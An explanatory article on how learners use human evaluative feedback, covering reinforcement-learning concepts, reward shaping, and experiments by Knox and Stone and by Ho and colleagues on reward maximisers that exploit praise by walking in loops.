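# Learning from human evaluative feedback: reward, punishment and correction as teaching signals

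## What evaluative feedback is

Evaluative feedback is a person's judgment of how good or bad a learner's most recent action was, without any indication of what to do instead. Examples include saying "good dog", scolding, pressing a button to score a robot's last movement, and giving a chatbot's reply a thumbs-down. The person who gives the feedback is the teacher, and the animal, child, robot or program whose behaviour it is meant to change is the learner.

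Evaluative feedback carries little information. A dog that hears "bad dog" can learn that one action was wrong, but not which other action was right. Even after "good dog", it cannot tell whether something better was available. People still rely on such feedback, partly because judging an action is often easier than performing it. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) compares the teacher to a sports coach, who usually cannot perform at the athlete's level but whose comments still help the athlete improve.

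Evaluative feedback can be a number between −1 and 1, a yes-or-no signal, a word such as "Bravo!" or a label such as "correct" or "wrong" (Najar and Chetouani, 2021, *Reinforcement Learning With Human Advice*). Teachers have given it through buttons, speech, gestures and recordings of their brain activity.

### A dog, a garden and a house

In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) asked people to train virtual dogs in a yard of nine square tiles. The dog starts at the bottom left, and the house is at the top right. The dog must stay out of the four garden tiles that fill the bottom right.

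| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | path | path | house |
| **Middle** | path | garden | garden |
| **Bottom** | start | garden | garden |

The route to teach is therefore up, up, right, right. The yard allows 24 moves (two from each corner, three from each side tile and four from the centre), and only four are on that route. After each move, the teacher sets a slider anywhere from −1 to +1. Its five marked points are, in order, a mild electric shock, a scolding, doing nothing, "Good dog!" and a few treats.

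Ho, Littman and colleagues used an earlier version of the task in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (2015). They chose dogs because most people are familiar with them but do not credit them with sophisticated thinking.

### Other ways to teach the same dog

Najar and Chetouani sort teaching signals by whether the teacher performs the task. If the teacher does, the signal is a demonstration; otherwise, they call it advice. Advice can be a general rule given before the learner starts, or it can be given at a particular moment while the learner is working. Advice at a particular moment is guidance if it concerns what the learner should do next, and feedback, which includes evaluative feedback, if it concerns what the learner has already done.

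A *programmed reward function* needs no teacher during training. A programmer writes a rule once, such as +1 whenever the dog enters the house and 0 otherwise, and the computer applies it at every step. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a calculus problem whose answer is 117. The rule gives a language model 1.0 for that number and 0.6 for 118, which results from a single known mistake near the end of the solution.

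In a *demonstration*, the owner walks the path while the dog watches. The dog sees the right actions, but the owner doesn't judge the dog's own actions. People who teach robots often demonstrate a task by guiding the robot's arm through it by hand.

An *instruction* comes before the action, as when the owner says "up" while the dog is still on the start tile. It names one thing to do, and the dog only has to understand and obey.

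For a *comparison*, the teacher watches recordings of two walks and picks the better one. Najar and Chetouani count this as evaluative feedback, while Zhang and colleagues give it a category of its own. A separate category makes sense because one walk can be better than the other even if the dog trampled the garden on both, so a comparison does not show whether either walk was acceptable. Developers of language models use comparisons heavily. The usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first fits a reward model, a learned function that predicts how a person would rate a piece of behaviour, and then trains the language model to score well on it. According to Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, comparisons have become so common that many researchers treat RLHF and learning from comparisons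 as the same thing, although a reward model can equally well learn from ratings, corrections or demonstrations.

A *correction*, like a verdict, comes after the action, but it also indicates what was wrong or how the behaviour should change. When the dog steps right, into the garden, the owner says "no, up". Najar and Chetouani reserve the term *corrective feedback* for signals that identify the right action. The wider definition used here is more useful because teachers often give less information than that, as when they say "too fast" without naming a speed.

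In practice, teachers mix all of these, often in the same sentence ("bad dog, get out of there"). Researchers also use the terms inconsistently. Najar and Chetouani found that some papers call evaluative feedback a kind of advice, others call demonstrations advice, and others use "feedback" alone to mean evaluations in one case and corrections in another.

### Policies, value and advantage

Most algorithms for learning from evaluative feedback come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to collect more of a numerical reward.

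The *state*, s, is the situation the learner is in. For the dog, it is the tile the dog stands on. An *action*, a, is something the learner can do in that state, such as stepping up. The *reward*, r, is the number the learner receives after the action. The *policy*, π, is the learner's rule for choosing actions, usually a probability for each action in each state. An untrained dog might go up from the start tile half the time and right the other half.

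A reinforcement learner tries to maximise long-run reward, and designers usually make later rewards count for less. They multiply each reward by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 delayed by three steps is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.729.

*Value* is the total discounted reward that the learner can expect. The value of a state, V(s), assumes that the learner starts there and follows its current policy. The value of an action, Q(s,a), assumes that it first takes action a and follows the policy only afterwards. If s′ is the state in which the action lands the learner, then, averaging over whatever chance is involved,

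Q(s,a) = r + γV(s′).

An action's *advantage* in a given state is its expected return minus the return the learner would achieve on average from that state under its current policy.

A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

Suppose a programmer gives the dog +1 for entering the house, −1 for every step onto a garden tile and 0 for any other step, with γ = 0.9. From the start tile, the dog goes up half the time and then keeps to the path. It reaches the house on its fourth step, so going up is worth 0.729. The other half of the time, it goes right, then up through two garden tiles and the top of the path, and also reaches the house on its fourth step. Going right is therefore worth −1 − 0.9 + 0.729, or −1.171. The value of the start tile is the average of the two, −0.221, so the advantage is 0.95 for going up and −0.95 for going right.

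When the dog has improved so much that it always goes up, the value of the start tile rises to 0.729, which is also the value of going up, so the advantage of going up falls to zero. Going up is still as good a step as before, but it is no longer better than what the dog normally does.

### What should the dog conclude?

This machinery doesn't settle what a human verdict is. When the dog in the yard has just taken one step up from the start tile and the teacher says "good dog", it is unclear what the dog should conclude. Barto (1995) asked "What does evaluative feedback evaluate?" about reinforcement learning in general.

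Researchers have built learners on four interpretations of a teacher's praise, such as "good dog". The praise may be a reward, like food, and the dog should act to get as much of it as possible over time. It may be the teacher's rating of a single step, which the dog should learn to predict so that it can choose the action the teacher would rate highest. It may be a comparison with the dog's current behaviour, so that "good dog" means "better than you usually do in that situation". Or it may be evidence about which action the teacher considers right, which the dog should weigh along with everything else it has heard.

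In the simplest tasks, it hardly matters whether the teacher means feedback as an incentive or as a signal. Ho and colleagues point out that if the learner only has to press one particular lever once, nobody can tell from the feedback which one the teacher means. Their 2015 paper also describes a toddler who gets a sticker for using the toilet. Her parents may be rewarding her to encourage the behavior, or they may be telling her that she did the right thing, but she ends up using the toilet either way.

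Different interpretations of evaluative feedback lead to different behavior when one action leads to another, because a learner that adds up praise over many steps can exploit it in ways the teacher didn't intend. A programmer has to choose an interpretation, knowingly or not, because the feedback must enter the learner's calculations somewhere. Najar and Chetouani classify existing methods by where it enters: some add the human signal to the reward, others use it to adjust the learner's estimates of value, and others use it to change the policy directly.

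### Reinforcement and punishment in psychology

Psychologists studied teaching by consequences long before engineers did, and some of their terms mean something different in machine learning. In psychology, *reinforcement* is a consequence that makes a behaviour more frequent, and *punishment* is a consequence that makes it less frequent. "Positive" and "negative" have nothing to do with good and bad. A consequence is positive if it adds something and negative if it takes something away. That gives four combinations:

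| | Behaviour becomes more frequent | Behaviour becomes less frequent |
|---|---|---|
| **Something is added** | Positive reinforcement: a treat when the dog sits | Positive punishment: a jerk on the leash when the dog pulls |
| **Something is taken away** | Negative reinforcement: pressure on the leash stops when the dog sits | Negative punishment: play stops when the dog bites |

Both leash examples follow the definitions in *Improving dog training methods*, a plan for a trial that compares reward-only training with training that also uses unpleasant stimuli. A related term, *extinction*, means that a behaviour declines because it is no longer reinforced.

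A training procedure is named for its effect on behaviour, so a trainer can be mistaken about which one she is using. If a dog enjoys any attention, it may jump up more often after a scolding, in which case the scolding was reinforcement. *Does training method matter*, a study that coded video recordings of lessons at dog-training schools, uses the terms "intended" positive punishment and "intended" negative reinforcement because the trainer's action alone does not show which procedure it is.

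Negative reinforcement is the most confusing of these terms. It *increases* a behaviour by ending something unpleasant, yet many people take it to mean harsh punishment. According to SUNY Cortland's teaching page *negative reinforcement (Avoidance conditioning)*, most classroom teachers make this mistake, and machine-learning researchers make it too. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) uses the phrase for training a language model on its wrong answers alone, each with a reward of −1, so that it produces them less often. A psychologist would call that punishment. When a paper on language models uses "negative reinforcement", it is safer to check the method than to rely on the phrase. "Punishment" is also used more loosely in writing about machines, where it usually means any negative signal from a teacher, whatever its effect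 on behaviour.

### Which action earned the verdict?

Even a learner that interprets "good dog" correctly has to work out what the praise was for. This is the problem of *credit assignment*, deciding which earlier action or actions a piece of feedback refers to. Barto describes the easy case as a series of separate trials in which each action is followed by an evaluation of that action alone. But he adds that actions have delayed consequences, and that an evaluation generally reflects everything the learner has done so far.

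The virtual yard is designed to be close to the easy case. The dog takes three seconds to turn and walk one tile, and then the program waits for the teacher's answer. A real dog keeps walking, so if its owner needs a second to react, "good dog" for the last step on the path may arrive as the dog steps into the flowers. Even a prompt scolding in the middle of the garden is ambiguous, because it could refer to the latest step, the earlier step off the path, or the whole excursion.

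Language models have the same problem on a larger scale. A model writes an answer as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token is in effect a separate action. In the method that Zhu and colleagues study, a checking program scores the finished answer and every token in it receives the same reward. If a solution has nine sound steps and a mistake in the tenth, all ten are penalised. In *Save the Good Prefix* (2026), Chen and colleagues use a large model to find the first wrong step, and they give a wrong answer more reward the later that step comes. This distinguishes between wrong answers, but within each answer the sound steps still receive the same credit as the mistake.

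Human teachers make credit assignment harder because their signals are sparse, late and costly. An engineering blog post, tianpan.co's *Why Your Thumbs-Down Data Is Lying to You* (2026), estimates that users explicitly rate 1 to 3 per cent of their interactions with AI products. This is one practitioner's figure and indicates only the order of magnitude, but at that rate a hundred conversations yield perhaps two ratings, each covering a whole reply or more.

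Human feedback takes much longer to collect than programmed rewards. Zhu and colleagues trained on batches of 1,024 mathematics problems with eight attempts at each, so a single batch required 8,192 judgments, which a checking program supplied automatically. A person who needed ten seconds per answer would have worked for almost 23 hours without a break, and training takes many batches. Programmed rewards can also give little information. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) still lists sparse, delayed and weakly informative rewards among the central obstacles in the field. But an engineer can get more programmed rewards by running the program again, which isn't possible with a human teacher.

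People nevertheless give such verdicts to many kinds of machines in 2026, including chatbots, coding agents, and robots that learn from button presses and spoken praise. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes chatbots that use human feedback to refine their replies during a conversation. *Constraining Participation* (2024) treats the feedback features in ChatGPT as a way for users to take part in developing the model. GitLab's *Phase 1 DAP User Feedback* sets out a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down for every response from the company's coding agent, Duo, so that its developers can see where the product needs work.

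## Treating feedback as a reward to be maximised

The simplest way to use a teacher's feedback is to substitute it for a programmed reward. The argument is that the teacher's signal is a reward, and a reinforcement learner looks for the behaviour that yields the largest discounted sum of reward, so the learner will end up doing what the teacher wants.

Ho and colleagues write this learner's estimate of an action's value as

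Q(s_t, a_t) = f_t + max_π E[γf_{t+1} + γ²f_{t+2} + …],

where f_t is the feedback on step t. This is the familiar value of an action with feedback in place of the programmed reward, except that it assumes the best possible behaviour after the first step instead of the current policy. The learner then picks the action with the highest value. This is convenient for an engineer, because any standard reinforcement learning algorithm will do, and the teacher needs only a button.

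However, the argument works only under the unstated assumption that the behaviour that collects the most feedback is also the behaviour the teacher wants. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) distinguish the learner's objective from the task's objective and show that a learner can do very well on its own objective while failing the task. Two early systems did not run into this problem.

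### Cobot

Cobot was a software character in LambdaMOO, a text-based virtual mansion whose visitors chatted and acted through typed commands. It spent most of its time in the Living Room, usually among five to twenty users. In *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Isbell, Shelton and colleagues (2000) describe what happened after they let Cobot act on its own initiative. Every few minutes it chose one of nine actions. It could stay silent, start a topic in one of four ways, call one of two kinds of "roll call", comment on the mood of the room, or introduce two users to each other. A roll call was a local word game in which everyone who agreed with a remark joined in.

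Any user could type a command to reward or punish Cobot. Cobot also counted commands that people already used on one another, such as "hug" and "spank", but gave them less weight. It credited all feedback to its latest self-initiated action. Some of that feedback was meant for Cobot's answers to users' questions, which were not part of the training, so the signal was noisy.

Users also wanted different things from Cobot, so its designers had it learn a separate policy for each user and act on a mixture of the policies of whoever was in the room. This kept the users who gave the most feedback from deciding how Cobot treated everyone else.

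Between May and October 2000, Cobot took 63,123 actions of its own and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users, or about one for every twenty actions. Most users soon lost interest, and 218 of them gave feedback 20 times or fewer. Cobot's policy stayed close to random for most users, but it learned the preferences of the few with strong tastes. "User M", who gave feedback 594 times, liked roll calls, and Cobot's policy for M chose them with probability 0.99. "User S" preferred comments on the mood of the room, and Cobot's policy for S chose them with probability 0.38, compared with 0.11 for a random choice. When either of them entered the room, Cobot's behaviour shifted towards that user's preferences.

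Yet Cobot's average reward, the standard measure of success in reinforcement learning, went down. Isbell and colleagues give two reasons. The first is that tastes changed, since people in LambdaMOO prized novelty and a trick that had amused them could start to irritate them. The second is that satisfied users stopped giving feedback, and both M and S gave less of it as Cobot got better at pleasing them. People may stop praising a behaviour because it is right, whereas a programmed reward would continue, so a learner that tries to maximise praise will register a loss even when its behaviour is still right.

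### A prosthetic arm

Pilarski, Dawson and colleagues trained a simulated robotic arm in much the same way in *Online Human Training of a Myoelectric Prosthesis Controller via Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2011). Some artificial limbs respond to electrical signals from the wearer's muscles, and adjusting the controller to a new wearer normally takes expert help. The researchers wanted wearers to do this themselves by approving or disapproving of what the arm did.

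They recorded signals from four muscle groups in the arm of one able-bodied person, who reached, relaxed and pulled back on cue. From these signals and the current joint angles, the learner set the speed of a simulated elbow and wrist. A trainer watched the arm on a screen with the target position drawn over it and pressed keys to give rewards of +0.5 or −0.5, with no key press counting as 0. The learning algorithm combined a "critic", which estimated the value of the current state, with an "actor", which changed the arm's movements according to whether things went better or worse than the critic had predicted.

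After a person had trained it for less than ten minutes, the arm held the target angles for most of the evaluation, including on muscle signals recorded on a different day. A programmed reward for being close to the target gave a similar result after two and a half times as many steps. The human-trained arm was sometimes off by a small, consistent amount, and Pilarski and colleagues attribute most of this error to what the trainer had been willing to accept. They also warn that prolonged inconsistent feedback could spoil a good controller, because unexpected rewards make the algorithm experiment more.

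The Cobot and arm experiments show that people can steer a reinforcement learner with rewards and punishments, but neither tested whether it is safe to maximise the *long-run* sum of that feedback. Cobot had the same nine actions to choose from whatever it did, and its discount factor was only 0.7. The arm's discount factor was 0.99, but its steps lasted five milliseconds, so, as Knox and Stone point out, a reward one second away counted for only about 13 per cent of its full value. Neither task had an end point that the learner might avoid reaching.

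### Walking in circles

The dog's walk in the yard ends at the house. Suppose its owner gives +1 for every correct step and −1 for every wrong one, and counts a step out of the garden as correct. If we ignore discounting for now, the direct route (up, up, right, right) earns 4.

Suppose the dog goes up once, to the path tile above the start, and from there walks up, right, down and left. The first two steps of this lap follow the path and earn +1 each. The step down goes into the centre garden tile and earns −1. The step left takes the dog out of the flowers and earns +1. The lap therefore earns 1 + 1 − 1 + 1 = 2, and the dog is back where the lap began. One lap followed by the walk home earns 6, and ten laps followed by the walk home earn 24. A reward maximiser has no reason ever to go in unless the owner sets a time limit, in which case it will circle for as long as it can and then go in.

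Feedback can be sensible for each action and still cause trouble when the learner adds it up. Ho and colleagues use the term *positive reward cycle* for a loop of actions that returns the learner to its starting point with more reward than punishment. In their example, an owner gives a dog a biscuit for each step towards the house and nothing for steps away from it. The dog paces back and forth on the path, because each unrewarded step back lets it earn another biscuit. Ho and colleagues found that people often give feedback that creates such loops.

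Ordinary discounting doesn't solve the problem. With γ = 0.9, the direct route is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729, or about 3.44, while going up once and then circling forever is worth about 5.76.

The owner can break the loop by increasing the penalty for stepping on the garden. Each lap contains three rewarded steps and one garden tile, so without discounting, the dog loses reward on each lap once the penalty exceeds 3. This is harder to arrange in the virtual yard, where the strongest punishment on the slider, the electric shock, is worth only −1. The owner would have to keep praise below a third of a point per step. "Good dog!" is worth about half a point, so a lap with three of them and a shock still gives the dog a net reward of about half a point.

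The owner could instead reward the dog only when it enters the house. Laps then earn nothing, and if future rewards are discounted at all, the dog does best by going in as soon as it can. But the shortest way across the flowers also takes four steps, so this reward alone wouldn't teach the dog to stay on the path. The owner would have to penalise walking through the garden as well.

### Which extra rewards are safe

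Engineers met the same problem with rewards they had programmed themselves. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a simulated cyclist to ride to a goal and added a bonus for progress towards it. The cyclist learned to ride in a loop and collect the bonus repeatedly. Adding to a task's own reward to speed up learning is called *reward shaping*, and this experiment became the standard cautionary example of it.

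Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are harmless. Give every state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, which can be any measure of how promising the state is. Then let the extra reward for moving from s to s′ be

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over a walk through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_T, the discounted extra rewards add up to

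[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γ^TΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

Each potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If the final state has a potential of zero, only −Φ(s₀) is left. The same is true if the walk never ends and γ is below 1, because γ^T shrinks towards zero. The remaining term depends only on where the learner started, so every policy's total shifts by the same amount and the policy that was best before is still best.

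The theorem's converse is that an extra reward without this form may make a worse policy look best unless the designer knows more about the task.

In the yard, a natural choice of potential is the negative of the number of steps to the house. The tile above the start has a potential of −3, the centre garden tile −2 and the house 0. Without discounting, the extra reward is +1 for each step that brings the dog closer to the house and −1 for each step that takes it further away. The table compares this extra reward with the owner's feedback over one lap.

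| Step in the lap | Owner's feedback | Potential-based reward |
|---|---|---|
| Up, along the path | +1 | +1 |
| Right, along the path | +1 | +1 |
| Down, into the garden | −1 | −1 |
| Left, out of the garden | +1 | −1 |
| **Whole lap** | **+2** | **0** |

They differ only on the last step. The owner sees the dog leaving the flowers and praises it, although it has moved further from the house. With a potential, any reward the dog gains on the way in is subtracted on the way out, so without discounting, the rewards around any closed loop must sum to zero. The owner's feedback sums to 2, so no potential could have produced it. People ordinarily praise a dog for what it chose to do, and they don't usually take back their praise for three good steps because the fourth led back to the beginning.

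There are two further obstacles to using the theorem for human feedback. First, it guarantees only that adding the extra reward preserves the best policy under some *other* reward. If the dog received only potential-based feedback, every route to the house would total 4, including those across the flowers, and the dog would have no reason to prefer the path. Second, Bahrpeyma notes that the classical guarantee assumes a potential that stays the same over time. Human feedback changes as training goes on, as it did with Cobot's users.

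*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found that potential-based terms made a humanoid robot learn only marginally faster. The method is still useful to engineers who write their own rewards, because the results depended much less on how large they made the potential-based terms.

### Why short-sighted learners cope better

Knox and Stone asked how much of this matters with real teachers. They started from the fact that most trainers give more reward than punishment. In data from two earlier studies, where people taught programs to play Tetris or drive a simulated car up a hill, 45 of 46 trainers gave more positive than negative reward in total, and the other gave equal amounts. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose programs couldn't clear ten lines in a game gave more positive reward than negative.

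Because teachers give so much praise, some loop of actions will probably yield a net positive reward. If a loop gives an average reward of 0.5 per step and the discount factor γ is 0.99, repeating it forever is worth about 50, more than most teachers would think of giving for reaching the goal.

In the car task, Knox and Stone had a reinforcement learner maximise the reward predicted by models of 19 trainers' feedback, using different discount factors (γ). With γ = 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance, and with γ = 0.99, 18 did. The failing learners collected more predicted reward than the successful ones, so better learning made the outcome worse. This is strong evidence that the objective was at fault. One weakness is that the trainers had originally taught a program that maximised only immediate reward, and they might have behaved differently with one that also took future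 reward into account.

In the next experiment, online workers trained simulated robots live to cross a maze of 30 squares, in which the shortest route took 19 steps. They gave feedback with two keys, worth +1 and −1. Each worker trained one robot, with a γ of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. The more far-sighted the robots were (the higher their γ), the fewer learned to reach the goal. Each group had only seven to ten trainers, but the difference between the groups with a γ of 0 and a γ of 1 was very unlikely to be due to chance. In 35 of the 42 robots (83.3 per cent), the learned model of the trainer's feedback contained at least one positive reward cycle.

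Some trainers did adapt. With γ at 0.99 or 1, most gave more punishment than reward, and one trainer in the 0.9 group remarked that only the punishment key seemed to work. But half of the trainers who punished more than they rewarded had still created a loop somewhere. Constant punishment does get a reward maximiser to finish, since finishing is the only way to stop the punishment. However, the learner will head for the nearest exit, even if that is a pit rather than the goal.

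A learner with γ = 0 avoids this problem because it never adds up future rewards. On the path tile next to the house, the dog compares +1 for stepping right with −1 for stepping down into the garden, and it goes home. Looking a little way ahead is also safe, because with the feedback of +1 and −1 used above, circling becomes the better choice only when γ is above about 0.74. Knox and Stone noticed that nearly all earlier designers had chosen unusually low discount factors for human reward, often 0.7 or 0.75, although programmers who write their own rewards rarely go below 0.9.

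At γ = 0, though, the original argument mostly no longer applies, because the learner isn't maximising a long-run sum. It predicts how the teacher will rate each available step and takes the one with the best predicted rating. Knox and Stone's earlier system, TAMER, works the same way. The teacher then has to "micromanage", as they put it, because feedback on single steps can convey which steps to take but not what they are for.

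Their other remedy keeps the learner far-sighted but stops the task from ending at the goal. They reran the maze experiment with a robot that went straight back to the start when it reached the goal and carried on collecting reward. Robots with γ = 0.99 now did at least as well as short-sighted ones. The same change would work in the yard. If the dog reappears at the start whenever it enters the house, the direct route earns 4 points every four steps and the lap only 2, so the dog keeps going home.

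Far-sighted robots trained in this way had also learned something about the goal. Of the 19 that Knox and Stone had trained successfully with γ = 0.99, 18 could find the goal from all ten squares off the usual route. When the experimenters blocked that route, nine of the 19 found another way, while no robot with a γ below 0.9 did. This advantage is the best argument for continuing to treat feedback as a long-run reward.

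This result may not carry over to larger tasks. In a maze of 30 squares, the program could recalculate the value of every square about 40 times per step, but most practical algorithms mainly update the states near the learner's current position. When Knox and Stone used an algorithm of that kind, the robot needed an average of 272 steps to reach the goal for the first time, compared with 93 before. They suspect that praise is again the cause, because it gives visited squares higher values than unvisited ones, which are still at zero, and so the robot stays where it is. They advised using short-sighted learning for practical systems and leaving far-sighted learning to research.

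### When feedback really is an incentive

Treating feedback as a reward is still right when the teacher designs it as one. A dog that will do anything for a biscuit is maximising reward, whatever its owner means to say with the biscuit, so she should consider the total treats it can earn on the whole walk as well as whether each step deserves one. If the dog starts circling to earn more treats, she needs to notice and change her feedback. Ho and colleagues point out that a teacher can always remove a loop in a task like this by cutting the rewards for intermediate steps.

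In the yard, the programmer's rule from the earlier example (+1 for the house, −1 for each garden tile) also gives an owner good incentives to use. The dog then loses a point on each lap, and any route across the flowers loses it at least as many points as it gains at the house. With any discounting, the dog does best by taking the path without delay. To follow this rule, the owner must give the dog nothing for three correct steps in a row and reward it only on the fourth.

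## What people mean when they reward and punish

Ho and colleagues ran a series of experiments to find out whether people's teaching is better described as giving incentives or sending messages. According to the incentive hypothesis, people training a dog expect it to like biscuits and to do whatever brings more of them. According to the message hypothesis, they expect the dog to infer from a biscuit that the step was right, and to work out from many such signals what they want. An owner who gives her dog nothing for three correct steps is using feedback as an incentive, because withholding biscuits would make little sense if she meant them to show which steps are right.

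A learner has good reasons to treat feedback as a message. Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017), in *Social is special*, give the example of a father who praises his daughter for sharing her toys and punishes her for hoarding them. If she shares only to earn his praise, she has no reason to share when he is away, and the habit will fade. But if she takes his praise as information that sharing is worthwhile, his absence gives her no reason to stop. A message can also teach a learner about actions they haven't tried. A toddler whose mother scolds him for climbing onto a chair may realise that he also shouldn't climb from there onto the kitchen counter or play with the knife on it, because all three actions belong to one plan.

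These arguments concern what a learner could gain from feedback, but teachers may intend something else by it. To find out, Ho and colleagues used positive reward cycles, which are loops of actions that earn more reward than punishment. A teacher who rewards each correct step and punishes each wrong one sends a clear message, but she also gives a reward maximiser a reason to walk in circles. She should avoid such loops if she means her feedback as an incentive, or at least remove them once the learner starts to exploit them, but she has no need to if she means it as a message.

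### Twenty-four dogs, one step each

For the first experiment, Ho and colleagues recruited 40 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and lost one to a technical error. Each person trained a "school" of 24 dogs of different colours, one for each possible move in the yard. Each dog took a single step, which the participant rated. The order was random, except that no dog started where the previous one had stopped, so the steps didn't look like parts of one walk.

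The researchers also needed to know how each participant weighed punishments against rewards, so they asked whether a dog would prefer various sequences of feedback to nothing. Of the 39 participants, 35 thought a dog would accept two scoldings to be praised four times. They disagreed about shocks. Sixteen thought a dog would rather have a shock and a biscuit than nothing, 16 thought it would prefer nothing, and seven thought it wouldn't care.

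Ho and colleagues then checked each person's ratings for five possible loops. Stepping back and forth along the path counted if both steps earned a positive rating. A longer loop through the garden counted only if the participant had also indicated that a dog would prefer that mixture of feedback, or a less generous one, to nothing. This method needs no assumption about how many biscuits make up for a shock or how far ahead a dog looks. By this standard, 36 of the 39 participants "knowingly" produced at least one positive reward cycle.

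The slider values showed the same thing. In the longest loop, the dog walks up, up and right to the tile beside the house, then down through two garden tiles and left to the start. On average, participants' ratings for these six steps added up to +1.20. Ho and colleagues (2015) note that only one participant's ratings followed the pattern that would suit a reward maximiser.

The slider mixed physical consequences (a shock, treats) with verbal ones (scolding, praise), so some participants might have treated one half as incentives and the other as messages. Experiment 1b gave 40 new participants a purely physical scale (shock, tap, rub, biscuit) and another 40 a purely verbal one, from a harsh scolding to strong praise. Thirty-six people in the physical group and 35 in the verbal group knowingly produced a loop, and the two groups' ratings of the individual steps did not differ detectably.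 If people ever think in terms of incentives, they would probably do so when giving shocks and biscuits, but participants used these in the same way as words.

### Correct steps and permitted tiles

Ho and colleagues grouped the participants in the first experiment by their pattern of ratings. Fifteen closely fitted the message hypothesis, rewarding correct steps and punishing wrong ones. Neither hypothesis had predicted the behavior of a second group of 16, who rated the tile that the dog stepped onto. They rewarded any step onto the path, even if it led away from the house, and punished any step onto the garden. The other eight fell into several small groups.

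Most of the people who rated tiles had understood the task. Before it began, 11 of the 16 had mentioned going to the house when they described in their own words what the dog should learn. Ho and colleagues suggest that the raters may have been teaching in stages, starting with "stay on the path", or may have assumed that the dog could tell path from garden and would learn a rule about each.

Under both explanations, feedback can still be a message, but one that means "you may walk here" rather than "that was the right step". Suppose the dog is on the tile beside the house and hears "good dog" both for going in and for turning back. A learner that takes praise to mean "correct" would treat both moves as correct. The experiment is good evidence that people don't design incentives, but only 15 of the 39 participants clearly used feedback to mark the right action.

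### Praise for a dog that already knows the way

A sensible trainer might reward generously at first and phase the rewards out as the dog learns. If so, loops in the early feedback would do no lasting harm and would be weak evidence of what the trainer intended. To test this, Ho and colleagues had 37 people train a single dog over eight "game days". The researchers had fixed the dog's moves in advance so that it improved and then performed perfectly on days six and seven, but all the participants believed it was responding to them. On the eighth day it walked the six-step loop. The feedback for the loop still averaged +0.67, and 24 of the 37 participants gave it a positive total.

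Teachers may need more than two perfect days to stop giving rewards, so in experiment 2b, 41 new participants taught a dog that performed perfectly for seven days in a row. When the dog then walked the loop, their feedback averaged +0.19, not significantly different from zero. Rewards for correct steps on the way to the house had shrunk steadily but were still about 0.43, nearly the value of a "Good dog!".

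This is the weakest part of the case against incentives, because a teacher weaning her dog off treats would also give smaller and smaller rewards. Ho and colleagues reply that anyone who wanted to remove the loop could easily have made its total negative, and that they had tested only one loop. The second point is strong, because at 0.43 each, the three rewards in the shorter lap through the centre tile would outweigh even a full-strength shock, provided leaving the garden still earned as much as a step along the path.

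The decline is also hard to explain with the simplest version of the message hypothesis, because "that was right" is as true of a correct action on the twelfth day as on the third. The participants' daily ratings of the dog's ability correlated at 0.93 with its true ability, so they were following its progress closely and may have been praising it relative to what they had come to expect.

### Dogs that exploited their teachers

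In the third set of experiments, the dogs actually learned from their teachers. There were three versions, each with 180 participants. Each participant trained one of six kinds of learner for ten days, and a day ended when the dog reached the house or had taken ten steps. Two kinds used Bayesian inference to work out from the feedback which actions the teacher considered right. The other four maximised reward. Two of these learned the value of each step by trial and error, while the other two could plan ahead using a map of the yard. Within each pair, one learner started with high estimates of the reward for untried steps and the other started with neutral estimates.

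Ho and colleagues first used simulated teachers to check that the task was possible. A teacher that gave a large reward for entering the house and moderate punishments for entering the garden or walking backwards eventually succeeded with all six kinds of learner.

Human teachers got every kind of dog to stay on the path, but only the dogs that treated feedback as a message consistently went into the house. The reward maximisers tended to walk in loops that collected praise. In the first version, those that could plan learned the whole task less often than those that relied on trial and error, because they were better at finding these loops.

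The participants did not adapt. They gave reward maximisers as much for the intermediate steps as they gave the other dogs, and the planners, which exploited the participants most efficiently, received slightly more than the trial-and-error learners. The dogs in this version also moved at random a fifth of the time, which might have hidden what they were doing. Participants still didn't cut their rewards when the second version removed the random moves.

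The third version replaced the dog with Alex, a four-year-old boy who tracked mud into the house. Participants had to teach him to reach the bathroom along the wooden floor without stepping on the white carpet, using only praise and scolding. As before, they did better with learners that read feedback as a message, and they did not change their feedback when a learner exploited it.

### Did the teachers just miss the loops?

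These experiments show that people don't design feedback that works for a reward maximiser, but a person can intend feedback as an incentive and still design it badly. A manager who pays programmers for each bug they fix is offering an incentive, even if she doesn't foresee that some of them will write extra bugs. Ho and colleagues themselves call positive reward cycles a common mistake even among people who understand reinforcement learning.

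The word "knowingly" does not resolve this objection, because it means that a participant believed a dog would like a certain mixture of scolding and praise. She had rated the steps separately, in random order and for different dogs, so she may never have noticed that they formed a loop.

The third set of experiments is a better answer, because the teachers could watch the dog walk in circles. They also had a reason to care, since the instructions promised a bonus that depended on how well the learner later performed alone. A teacher who thought of her rewards as an incentive to walk should have stopped giving them when the dog walked in circles. She may still not have understood what was happening. A dog that keeps turning back looks as if it hasn't grasped the task, and the natural response is to praise the right steps again. But a teacher who responds this way is assuming that the dog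 has misunderstood her, which is close to the message hypothesis.

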